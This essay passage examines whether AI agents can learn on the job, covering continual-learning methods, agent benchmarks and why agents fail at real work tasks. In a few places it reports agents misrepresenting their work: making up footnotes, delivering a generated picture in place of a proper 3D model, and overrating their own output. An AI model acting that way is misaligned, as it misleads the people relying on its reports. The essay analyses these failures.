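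Patel admits that the world is much harder to simulate than a game. An assistant could invent thousands of train fares, but it could not learn from them that the firm makes an exception for one client. If it misunderstood the clerk's rule, it would practise the mistake. Simulation is more promising where the model can check the result, for instance by running the program it has written.

In Patel's scenario for the end of 2027, an AI works with someone for a week and receives a thumbs up or down. If the week went well, self-distillation or simulated practice transfers what it learned to the shared base model. But the model couldn't tell from one rating for a whole week which of its many decisions were good, so it would have to judge most of them itself.

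### Networks that stop learning

Most of these methods are designed to disturb a finished model as little as possible. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning research, instead wants to change the training algorithm so that a network can keep learning indefinitely. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), which he co-wrote, shows that a network trained on a series of thousands of image-recognition tasks gradually gets worse at learning new ones, a problem called loss of plasticity.

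Its remedy, continual backpropagation, combines ordinary training with steadily resetting selected parts of the network to fresh starting values. The paper reports that this solved the problem in its supervised experiments and in a preliminary test with reinforcement learning. The method restores the ability to learn but does not by itself protect what the network learned earlier, and an assistant that works for years would need both. Lampinen also points out that common techniques already reduce loss of plasticity considerably, and that some researchers attribute it to the abrupt changes between tasks in these experiments. Office work usually changes more gradually.

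### Cursor's Tab model and separate weights for each customer

Cursor's Tab model shows that frequent weight updates can work in a product, but its conditions are unusually favourable. Programmers accept or ignore each suggested edit within moments, which gives a clear training signal without extra work, and all users train the model towards the same goal.

A single customer has far less data. A firm whose 50 programmers each trigger 200 suggestions a day would need about 110 years to match the 400 million requests that Tab receives in a day. Most office work also has no equivalent of accepting a suggestion. A firm may not discover a bookkeeping error until the end of the year, and it may never give the model that feedback.

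Testing is another obstacle. A developer that updated a separate model for each of 1,000 customers every night would produce 365,000 versions a year. Automatic tests could catch a general decline, but only the customer could say whether the model had learned the right rule. Quick tests can also miss damage. Kaur and colleagues' models seemed fine until they had to reason at length.

Separate weights would keep one firm's confidential information out of another firm's answers, but they would also prevent the firms from learning from each other's experience, which is what makes the Tab model work. A client's details are also harder to delete from a model than from a file. Training spreads them over many weights, so the developer may have to go back to an earlier version and repeat all the training done since.

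The cost of running separate models comes mainly from reading their weights. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. The Nvidia chip from the earlier memory calculation reads 8 terabytes a second, so it needs 17.5 milliseconds to read all the weights for one token. At $3.40 an hour, that comes to about $16.50 per million tokens for a single user. If 100 users share the weights and the chip handles their requests together, each pays about 17 cents per million tokens, which is the hundredfold difference Patel describes.

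A LoRA for each customer would avoid most of this cost, because all customers would share the much larger set of original weights. If something went wrong, the developer could switch off the LoRA and still have the original model. However, Lin and colleagues note that a model can take in only a limited amount of new knowledge through such small additions. They may be enough for a firm's booking rules, but nobody has shown that they can hold what an employee learns in several years.

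## Benchmarks that test whether AI agents improve with experience

The training experiments mostly tested whether a model could learn new material without losing old abilities. An employer also wants to know whether a model does its tenth assignment better because it did the first nine. Most AI benchmarks don't test this, because they measure only what a model can do when it starts the job. A new model that scores 70% where its predecessor scored 50% may still repeat the same booking mistake all year.

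A test of learning needs a series of related tasks in which the agent can discover something no model could know from training, such as how a particular firm organizes its database. The tester runs the same system twice. In one run it keeps its history or notes from earlier tasks, and in the control run it starts each task without them. The difference between the scores is the gain from experience. Without the control, scores might rise only because the later tasks were easier.

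Suppose two assistants answer the same twenty questions about a firm's accounts, and each answer earns between 0 and 1:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, starting afresh | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Average score, keeping its experience | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Gain | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Gain as a share of the possible improvement | 10% | 30% |

A firm that needs the work done this week should choose A, although B learns far more. The last row divides each agent's gain by the difference between its fresh-start score and a perfect score, which is 0.30 for A and 0.60 for B. Without this adjustment, an agent that starts with a high score would look like a poor learner just because it had less room to improve.

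### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa's team at UC Berkeley, Snorkel AI and the University of Wisconsin–Madison uses this kind of score in Continual Learning Bench. The benchmark has 301 problems in six series, which experts in each field reviewed for realism.

| Task | Problems | What a system could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions from an unfamiliar database | 40 | How the tables store prices, dates and so on |
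| Fix bugs in two Python projects | 19 | Where the main code is and how to run the tests |
| Find occupied radio channels in noisy scans | 90 | Which transmitters exist but are silent at the moment |
| Forecast a furniture retailer's sales | 12 | Growth rates that hold across stores |
| Play poker against three types of opponent | 120 | Each opponent's fixed habits |
| Estimate survival rates for a fictional disease | 20 | How patients' traits affect survival across five studies |

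In the database task, a system can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer after *q* queries scores 1 − *q*/15, which gives 0.93 after one query and 0.6 after six. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.21 when it started each question afresh. Keeping its history raised the average to 0.55, an increase equal to 44% of the possible improvement.

The researchers combined five models with several kinds of memory. The simplest, plain in-context learning, keeps the whole history in the context window. With a notepad, the model maintains its own notes. Mem0 extracts facts automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant ones at each step, while ACE builds up a playbook of lessons. In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's leaderboard gave these averages for the two models that the team had tested with several kinds of memory:

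| Model | Memory | Score with experience | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole history | 19.6% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 18.5% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 13.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Whole history | 18.9% | 18.9% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 14.8% | 22.4% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 10.4% | 15.6% | $14 |
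| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 5.7% | 12.0% | $27 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 6.6% | 7.7% | $63 |

In the score column, 0% is what GPT-5.4 achieved without experience and 100% is the maximum. The paper concludes that plain in-context learning beats dedicated memory systems. This is clearly true of ACE, which cost more than three times as much as keeping the whole history in context and gained less than half as much. It is less clear for Mem0, which gained slightly more than the whole history did but ended with a lower score because it started lower. Small differences mean little here, since the paper had reported a gain of only 7.8% for the notepad with GPT-5.4. Keeping the whole history is also much easier for a few dozen problems than for a year of work.

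A gain of 24% is better than it sounds, because no learner could reach 100%. A perfect score on the database task would require answering even the first question without looking at the database. Snorkel AI is still measuring how well people do on some of the tasks, so the gap between the best systems and a human learner is not yet known.

Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) found in *Routed Continual Learning* that, in the first release, agents fixing bugs could look up later fixes in the project's version history. The official tests for each fix were also already in the agents' workspace. The scores for the bug-fixing task are therefore little evidence of whether agents learned, but the other five tasks did not have this problem.

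### How experience can make agents worse

In poker, five of the twelve systems won less with experience than without it, even though their opponents followed fixed rules. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad won 115 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) over 120 hands, but 317 when it started each hand fresh. The researchers ran the test without experience only once for each system and task, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

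In the transcripts, one agent decided after a sales forecast that it had predicted too many sales of king-size bed frames in New York, so it forecast about 228 a year for the next five years. When its next score was slightly lower, it decided it had predicted too few and forecast growth of about 16% a year for the same product. It let the latest result outweigh data from many earlier rounds. In the database task, agents often made the opposite mistake and held on to wrong early beliefs despite feedback that their answers were incorrect.

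Another agent failed to use what it had already seen. In the fifteenth medical problem, the data lacked the traits that defined 28 of the 36 patient groups. Earlier studies had recorded these traits, but the agent decided that the groups "don't apply here" and assigned the overall average to all 28. It earned 0.005 points, compared with an average maximum of 0.162.

Plasticity is the ability to take in new information, and stability is the ability to keep and reuse old information. Continual Learning Bench counts the gain on the first problem under each set of conditions as stability, because only older experience can help there, and the gain on all the other problems as plasticity. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information. Claude Code and the systems that kept the whole history were the most plastic. These figures are rough. The database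 task has only two sets of conditions, so its stability score depends on two of its 40 questions, and no system has any experience yet when it answers the first.

AgentCL, a benchmark that Shu and colleagues published in June 2026, controls more closely what agents can reuse. In some of its task series, later tasks build on solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, which ordinary series do not guarantee. It covers programming, online research and language reasoning, according to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), and measures plasticity, stability and generalisation (how well lessons carry over to other tasks). Shu and colleagues found that results for different memory designs differed little on ordinary series but clearly on the controlled ones, so an agent that seems unable to learn may have had nothing useful to remember.

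Memory can also deteriorate as a model keeps rewriting it. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compared lessons that a model updated batch by batch with lessons it drew from the same experience all at once. The lessons updated in batches led to scores 17 to 38 percentage points lower. This is a serious problem for jobs, where experience arrives gradually. It might help to keep the original records and occasionally rewrite the lessons from scratch.

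Agents can still benefit from memory despite these failures. *SCLATE* (2026) simulated 30 workdays with ten models, and every model scored higher with each kind of memory than with none. But in 11 of 50 comparisons, adding a separate memory system to the one built into the agent's software lowered the score.

### Mixed work

Continual Learning Bench runs each of its six tasks separately, whereas a clerk may deal with invoices, travel and a customer complaint in one morning. Philip and colleagues at Meta shuffled all 301 of the benchmark's problems together with 97 simulated conversations with bank customers. They tested Claude Opus 4.7, which was also in the original tests, and three newer models. With one history shared across all the tasks, the four models gained on average only 1.5% of the possible improvement.

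The researchers then had a model identify which group of earlier problems each new problem resembled, and loaded only that group's history. This raised the average gain to 22.2%. Letting the model also choose among five kinds of memory raised it to 28.0%, at about a third of the cost of the shared history. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding the right experience. The comparison somewhat favours separate histories, since each could hold 100,000 tokens, while the shared history had to fit all the problems within the same limit.

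*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) isolates this effect in a series of code repairs. The stored skills stayed the same, and whether a useful skill raised or lowered overall performance depended only on which tasks could retrieve it. Similarly, the accounts clerk's rule about train fares could cause mistakes if the assistant applied it to employees as well as contractors.

### When the weights have to change

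None of these tests of leading models updated any weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* did, using Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, for most of its experiments. It compared eight methods under four kinds of change:

| What changes | Test | What worked | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Software tools, then finance, then biology | Self-distillation ended at or above its starting level in all three | Rewritten instructions soon lost their gains |
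| Individual facts | Monthly changes in Wikipedia | Reinforcement learning picked up some new facts and kept the old ones | Rewritten instructions picked up more, but damaged facts that had not changed |
| A slow trend | Predicting share prices from annual reports, 2015–2020 | Self-distillation improved on later years | Rewritten instructions and reinforcement learning got worse on later years |
| The results of the agent's own actions | Chains of steps in an email program | Both a written playbook and training helped | All versions did very badly at ten steps |

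The paper concludes that written instructions alone are not enough in most of these conditions. The case for weight updates is strongest when the subject changes, because the model had to learn several skills and keep them all. The case is weaker for the share prices, because although self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on later years, compared with roughly 50% before training, hardly any later years were left to test it on by then.

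Self-distillation did badly when facts changed, and its score on facts that had not changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 out of 1. In the MIT experiments on natural disasters, the same technique had taught a model new facts very well, probably because the teacher had an example answer in its context. Here the teacher was the model from the previous stage, which pulled the student back towards outdated answers.

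The best method scored only 0.24 on the new facts. The paper did not test looking up the current Wikipedia article, which would probably have worked much better, as it did in the MIT experiments. When a system can look up changed facts, they are therefore a poor argument for updating its weights.

Tasks in the email program were chains of steps that each built on the last, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to a message. A playbook raised the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter model on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from zero to 40%, but only to 6.7% on ten-step chains. The training data came from a stronger agent's successful attempts, so the smaller model could copy that agent instead of learning from its own mistakes.

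Context seems to be enough for procedures and facts that someone can write down, while lasting skills in several fields may require changing the model's weights. But the paper mostly tested one small model without extended reasoning, and larger models make better use of their context, so the boundary could be quite different for today's leading models.

### What the tests leave out

The longest series in Continual Learning Bench has 120 poker hands, and SCLATE simulates 30 workdays. Nobody has published a comparable test that follows an agent through six months of real work, when old notes conflict, people leave, and some decisions turn out months later to have been wrong.

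The feedback is also clearer than in most office jobs. Agents usually find out quickly whether a test failed, how a forecast scored or which cards an opponent held. The exception is the medical task, where agents never see a score. Agents also learned the least on this task, and seven of the twelve systems did worse with experience. This may be due to the difficult data as well as the missing feedback, but it is a bad sign for jobs with little explicit feedback.

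Colleagues barely appear in these tests. In Philip and colleagues' experiment, another model played the bank customers, and *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) imitates settings where people and AI work together, again with fixed weights. The goals also stay the same. The database changes halfway through, but the criteria for a good answer don't. An employee may also have to notice that the firm now cares more about speed than thoroughness.

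### Whether newer models learn more or only start higher

Continual Learning Bench's public leaderboard can't be used to answer this, because in late November it still listed only the twelve systems it launched with. Philip and colleagues' mixed series includes some later models. The scores with experience are for the version that sorted problems into groups and chose a kind of memory for each.

| Model | Starting afresh | With experience | Difference in percentage points |
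|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.0% | 24.3% | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.8% | 40.1% | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.0% | 46.4% | 33.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −5.5% | 21.3% | 26.8 |

Opus 5 ended 15.8 points above the older Opus 4.7, but 11.8 points of that gap came from a higher starting score and only 4.0 from a larger gain. Opus 5 did slightly worse with one shared history than when it started afresh. These results suggest modest progress in learning, though they compare only two models.

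Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* provides stronger evidence of progress. Agents play a little-known board game ten times, taking notes as they go. Epoch compares the better of the last two games with the better of two games played by the same model without practice. In July 2026, the difference was close to zero or negative. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more of the game's 21 objectives with practice than without it, and other leading models achieved two or three more. Epoch also found that more capable models take better notes. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), which has agents write reusable skills over series of 100 subtasks, similarly reports that stronger models benefit more reliably from doing so.

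So some of the newest models learn more from practice, at least in one game. An outside audit in July had found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and didn't fix contradictions, and that the set-up might understate what they could learn. Epoch also tried runs of 18 games instead of 10, but the extra practice made little difference. It stopped these longer runs in September because of their cost, so it is unclear whether the newest models would keep improving with more games.

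## What stops AI agents from finishing real work tasks

An agent that learns well from practice may still fail at the work for other reasons. In a comment on Patel's first essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, from June 2025, Greenblatt guessed that something other than learning on the job held AI back on most useful tasks. He gave the example of programming, where agents working alone could not match a person who had three hours for a task, usually because the agents were bad at acting over many steps or were confused. A person learns little about an employer in three hours, so a lack of learning could hardly explain the difference. Greenblatt also thought AI companies weren't trying more complex ways for AI to learn while in use because they could gain more by fixing other weaknesses.

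If he is right, agents should fail mostly for reasons that six months with the same employer would not fix. The most likely reasons are mistakes that accumulate over many steps, difficulty using software made for people, failure to check finished work, and poor judgement on problems without a clear right answer.

### Mistakes over many steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability p and a single mistake ruins the result, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes only 37% of 100-step tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 steps per task in OSWorld 2.0, a test of office work on a computer. At that length, tiny differences in reliability matter a great deal:

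| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 73% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 97% |

The formula underestimates the success rate when the agent can recover from mistakes. Suppose it makes a mistake in 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten. Then only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected mistake, so the agent completes 90% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. People also make many mistakes, and they finish their work because they catch most of them. But the agent has to notice a mistake while it can still undo it, for example by correcting a wrong figure in a draft email before sending it.

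Mistakes also aren't independent. An agent that misreads a booking rule at the start may get fifty entries wrong, and correcting that one misreading would fix them all.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures reliability with time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. In late 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of nearly five hours but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. An employer who needs dependable work could therefore hand over only much shorter tasks than the better-known 50% figure suggests.

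If Opus 4.5 made mistakes at a constant rate, its 80% horizon would be ln(1/0.8)/ln 2 ≈ 0.32 times its 50% horizon, or about an hour and a half, and it would succeed at 94% of 27-minute tasks. Its actual success rate at that length was 80%, which suggests that it failed some fairly short tasks for reasons that had little to do with their length.

Greenblatt's example quickly became outdated. By May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, which is about the longest horizon METR could reliably measure with its tasks. However, those tasks are mostly in software, and the figures do not carry over well to other work.

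### Using software made for people

An agent that works on a screen takes a screenshot, decides what to do, clicks or types, and takes another screenshot. In 2025 Patel expected these agents to improve slowly. An agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had done the task correctly, and images require more computing power than text. Developers also had no collection of recorded computer use comparable to the text on the internet. Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do his business's taxes, including chasing missing invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week.

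Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) cites a METR finding that time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than the main time horizon. A five-hour main horizon would then correspond to three to eight minutes of visual computer use, although both horizons were growing at about the same rate.

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests longer work of this kind with 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to follow a policy document, match receipts in an email account with charges at a bank, find the employee's details in an earlier report, and react to an email that arrives while it is working. The researchers check the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. A task counts as complete only if the agent meets them all, but a partial score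 gives credit for those it meets.

| Model | Tasks completed | Average partial score | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |

In the June 2026 results, with up to 500 steps, Opus 4.8 completed a fifth of the tasks and cost about $350 per completed task. An employer would also have to pay someone to check which tasks it had completed.

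The agent's average partial score of 55% includes the 20.6% of tasks it completed, which score 100%. The tasks it didn't finish averaged only (54.8 − 20.6)/79.4 ≈ 43%, so it was typically a long way from success when it failed.

The researchers conclude that basic control of the screen is no longer the main problem. Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, whose tasks take a person about two minutes. In the longer tasks, agents forget stated requirements, overlook new messages, guess when they should ask the user, and submit work without checking it. Screen control still causes some failures. In a travel-booking task, for example, an advertisement moves around the screen, and its close button has moved by the time the agent clicks. Of the tasks that take a skilled person under half an hour, only 11% were also easy for the agents.

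Later results are hard to compare. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) runs the same tasks but also lets the agent type commands and run scripts, so it doesn't test on-screen work alone. OpenAI claimed on its September launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model set a new standard in using computers and browsers.

A related test, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, gives a better idea of recent progress. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the listed results on 122 long professional tasks, with a pass rate of 45.9% and a score of 77.4%. However, Yuan and colleagues found that only about a third of the exam's public tasks relied mainly on graphical software. Agents can do the rest with commands and code, which suit them better.

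### Whole assignments

Three other benchmarks test complete pieces of work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects that freelancers had already done, such as product animations, floor plans and data analysis. An agent receives the client's brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. OpenAI's GDPval covers tasks from 44 occupations, and APEX-Agents, from the data company Mercor, covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared the three in February 2026:

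| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Information supplied | Only what the task requires | Only what the task requires | Relevant files among many irrelevant ones |
| Grading | People compare the result with a professional's | People compare the result with a professional's | An AI model checks a list of criteria |
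| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

Models did much better on GDPval tasks than on APEX-Agents tasks, even though the GDPval tasks take people longer. This may be because models didn't have to find the relevant files in GDPval. But Mercor's experts also revised the APEX-Agents tasks to make them harder for AI, and the two benchmarks are graded differently, so we can't tell the reason from the scores alone.

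Scores on the Remote Labor Index have changed most since then. In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in the 10 November ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%.

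Better testing conditions explain some of the increase in scores. At first, agents had an hour per project and little suitable software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their work. But Brand and Burnham note that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% even though it had much more time and software than the first agents. Most of the later progress therefore probably came from better models and the second agent's criticism.

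This is good evidence for Greenblatt's view. An agent starts each project with only the brief and the files, so it doesn't need prior experience with the client. The best score rose sixteenfold in about a year because of improvements unrelated to learning on the job.

The results also show that task length alone doesn't determine whether agents succeed. In OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. In the Remote Labor Index, the success rate did not fall as projects got longer. The Center for AI Safety points out that current models can finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, but can't do some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music. The two results probably differ because OSWorld 2.0 deliberately uses tasks whose steps depend on one another,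 whereas many freelance projects take long because they contain many small details.

### A researcher's own tasks

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate three tasks from his own job with AI agents. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, and the agents failed all three.

He first asked Claude Code to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The site worked, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's, and it lacked features such as a way to compare scenarios.

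Ho then asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article from survey results he supplied. The first draft had no graphs, left out some survey questions and gave unsupported explanations. Ho wrote about forty comments over two rounds, as colleagues would on his own drafts. The revisions fixed some problems but introduced others, and he eventually thought it would be easier to start again.

The third task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website, which takes him about two hours. Claude had trouble even copying and pasting. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, transferred the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

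Epoch has since turned this into a larger test based on its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, including the two in the title, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. So the model that completes 41% of the freelance projects still falls short in an office where it has to find out more for itself. However, Epoch is one small research organisation and applies its own standards.

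### Checking finished work

An agent has to find a mistake before it can fix it. In OSWorld 2.0, agents devoted less than 7% of their activity to fixing mistakes, even though they left most of their tasks unfinished. In an expense task, one agent read the rules and compared the bank charges, but still submitted a claim with wrong entries and missing documents.

Mazeika and colleagues found the same weakness, especially in work that an agent has to look at or try out, such as a building design or a game. In the July version of the test, one agent does the work and a second, the critic, opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the result with the brief. The first agent keeps revising until the critic approves the work or the money runs out. The Center for AI Safety says that agents are too optimistic about their own work and that the critic improves the results.

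AI critics make mistakes too. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about how often four earlier models succeeded. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. It was much worse at deciding whether a client would accept a particular piece of work, because that often requires inspecting the files in professional software. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, and a judge that looked only at the picture would have missed that the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen.

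Poor self-checking harms both an agent's current task and any learning from it, because an agent that rates its bad work as good will learn to repeat it.

### Judgement on open-ended problems

Some work, such as research, has no checklist to follow. A researcher has to decide which question is worth asking, which result is surprising and when the evidence is good enough. An agent can carry out every step correctly and still produce something nobody wants if it makes these decisions badly.

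Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 with teams of scientists on difficult biology problems and concluded that it shows "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" (quoted by thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it exaggerated the novelty of small variations on existing work and misjudged which technical details mattered. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, an enthusiastic November 2026 review from One Useful Thing, likewise says that the model's remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or made-up facts.

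It is unclear whether experience would fix this. Human researchers learn much of their judgement by seeing which of their ideas work, which supports Patel's argument. But a model has read far more research than any person, and its developer could train it on examples of good and bad ideas before release.

### Which failures experience could fix

Published failures can be sorted by whether an agent would likely avoid them after working for the same employer for some time.

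| Failure | Where it occurred | Would experience with the employer help? |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks where a moving advertisement used to be | OSWorld 2.0 | No, the agent has to see and act faster |
| Forgets a file format stated in the instructions | OSWorld 2.0 | Hardly, because it already had the information |
| Delivers an 8-second video instead of an 8-minute one | Remote Labor Index | No, because the request was clear |
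| Makes a 3D part that looks right but has the wrong dimensions | OSWorld 2.0 | Somewhat, but practice before release would also help |
| Overlooks a chat message that changes the order | OSWorld 2.0 | Somewhat, if it learned that this manager often changes orders by chat |
| Does not find personal details in an earlier report | OSWorld 2.0 | Yes, someone who had filed claims before would know where to look |
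| Writes in a style the editor dislikes | Epoch AI's trial | Yes, if it could apply what the editor said last time |
| Exaggerates how new an idea is | Anthropic's biology test | Possibly, with feedback from experts |

This sorting involves some guesswork, because the tests did not repeat the tasks with agents that had practised them. It also doesn't show how common each kind of failure is. The best counts come from Mazeika and colleagues, who examined about 400 evaluations of 2025 models. They found that 46% of the agents' work was of poor quality, 36% was incomplete, 18% included corrupted files and 15% was inconsistent, for example because a house's appearance changed between views (one piece of work could have several faults). Experience with an employer would do little to prevent incomplete or corrupted work, because an agent can check for an empty file without knowing the client. Whether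 it would also improve quality is less clear, since freelancers improve through years of comments from clients.

Ho's article is also evidence against the view that learning is the main limit. Claude had his forty comments in its context, so it did not have to remember anything between sessions, yet it still could not produce an article he would use. Ho thought weak data analysis and graphs held Claude back, but that it also knew too little about his preferences, which longer experience with him might have fixed.

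In OSWorld 2.0, agents also lose information they gathered earlier in the same task. This is a memory problem, but not a lack of continual learning, because the agent needs the information only until the task is finished. Better notes or better use of long context could solve it, even if the agent didn't improve from one task to the next.

Most of the failures with a clear cause therefore support Greenblatt's view. They come from weak attention to the task, weak checking or slow reactions, which are weaknesses an agent would have at any employer.

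### What a complete brief hides

These tests are much less informative about jobs. The Remote Labor Index and GDPval supply everything the agent has to know, which makes it possible to tell a lack of ability from a lack of information. But this means they don't test whether an agent can learn that information itself, as Patel says employees do. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out work that involves a team or conversations with a client. Brand and Burnham expect that even near-perfect scores on the three benchmarks would mean that people delegate more tasks to AI, not that AI does their jobs from start to finish.

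The invented system described earlier has a probability of 0.9 for reliability, 0.5 for computer use and 0.5 for job-specific knowledge, so it completes 22.5% of assignments at the firm. A benchmark that supplies all the knowledge in effect raises the knowledge probability to 1, so the system scores 45%. If its developer then perfects computer use, the benchmark score rises to 90%, but the system still completes only 45% of assignments at the firm. Someone who looked only at the benchmark would think the system was nearly ready for the job and would miss that knowledge of the firm had become the main limit.

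In 43 of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0, the agent has to work out something it isn't told, such as where an employee number appears in an old report. These were among the tasks on which agents did worst. But agents start each task with no experience from earlier ones. A clerk who had filed ten expense claims would already know the employee number, the account codes and the website's quirks, so some of what looks like poor reasoning may be inexperience.

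Greenblatt's claim was about separate, well-described tasks, and it is therefore convincing for those. We can't tell from these tests whether his view or Patel's is right for whole jobs, although the poorer results at Epoch are what we would expect if missing context also mattered.

As models improve, the main limit can change. Ho gives the example of podcast interviews. If AI wrote better questions than his colleagues do, they would still have to think of good follow-up questions during the conversation. Similarly, if agents stop delivering empty files and forgetting instructions, a larger share of the remaining failures will come from what they don't know about the employer.

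### Whether better learning would repair the rest

Patel could reply that Greenblatt's "something else" often results from not learning. People are careless at first too, and become reliable by remembering what went wrong and changing how they work.

An agent that learned not to repeat its mistakes could finish many more tasks. Suppose it makes a lasting mistake in 1% of steps, and half of these repeat mistakes it has made before in the same office. If it stopped repeating them, its success rate over 100 steps would rise from 37% to 61%. If nine out of ten were repeats, it would rise to 90%, the same as if the agent repaired nine out of ten mistakes on the spot. An agent that had copied several articles to Substack could also remember that footnotes need special treatment, instead of making up footnotes again.

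But developers can remove many of the same mistakes for every customer at once, before release. Progress on the Remote Labor Index shows how quickly this can work, at least for tasks that many clients need and that a model can practise in a copy of the software. Learning on the job has a clear advantage only for mistakes that depend on one employer's habits.

Learning also depends on some of the abilities it is supposed to improve, such as noticing mistakes. The clerk's assistant can't learn from a wrong booking that neither it nor the clerk has noticed. In Continual Learning Bench, agents learned least on the one task where they never saw a score. An independent critic might provide some of the missing feedback, but an agent that relied on the AI judge that accepted more than twice as many projects as people did would have learned to accept bad work.

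## What company adoption and revenue show

Most tests of AI agents use assignments that someone chose and described in advance. In a firm, the same agents have to work with existing staff, rules and old software. In December 2025 Patel thought that AI provided little value to firms outside programming. People disagree about how much of this is due to the models and how much to the firms.

### Whether slow adoption is an excuse

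In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel rejects the common explanation that new technology takes a long time to spread through the economy, calling it "cope for missing capabilities". He thinks an AI with a person's abilities would be easier to take on than a new employee, because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and pick up the skills of the AI workers already there. Hiring a person is also risky because bad candidates are hard to tell from good ones, whereas a firm could copy a model it already trusted. Since companies hire people all the time despite these drawbacks, Patel concludes that the models lack abilities people have.

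He quotes a passage in which Byrnes asks how skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants manage to join a new economy immediately. Byrnes argues that AGI will be able to do whatever they do. His definition of AGI is demanding. In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, Byrnes (2025) describes a system that can do what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies and learning new skills, and says it does not exist yet.

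This argument is a good reply to anyone who expects human-level AI to spread as slowly as earlier machines did, but it is less useful for explaining slow adoption today. If human-level AI would spread immediately and today's AI doesn't, then today's AI is not at human level, and Amodei agrees with that. The argument does not show which ability is missing. It could be learning on the job, reliability or computer use.

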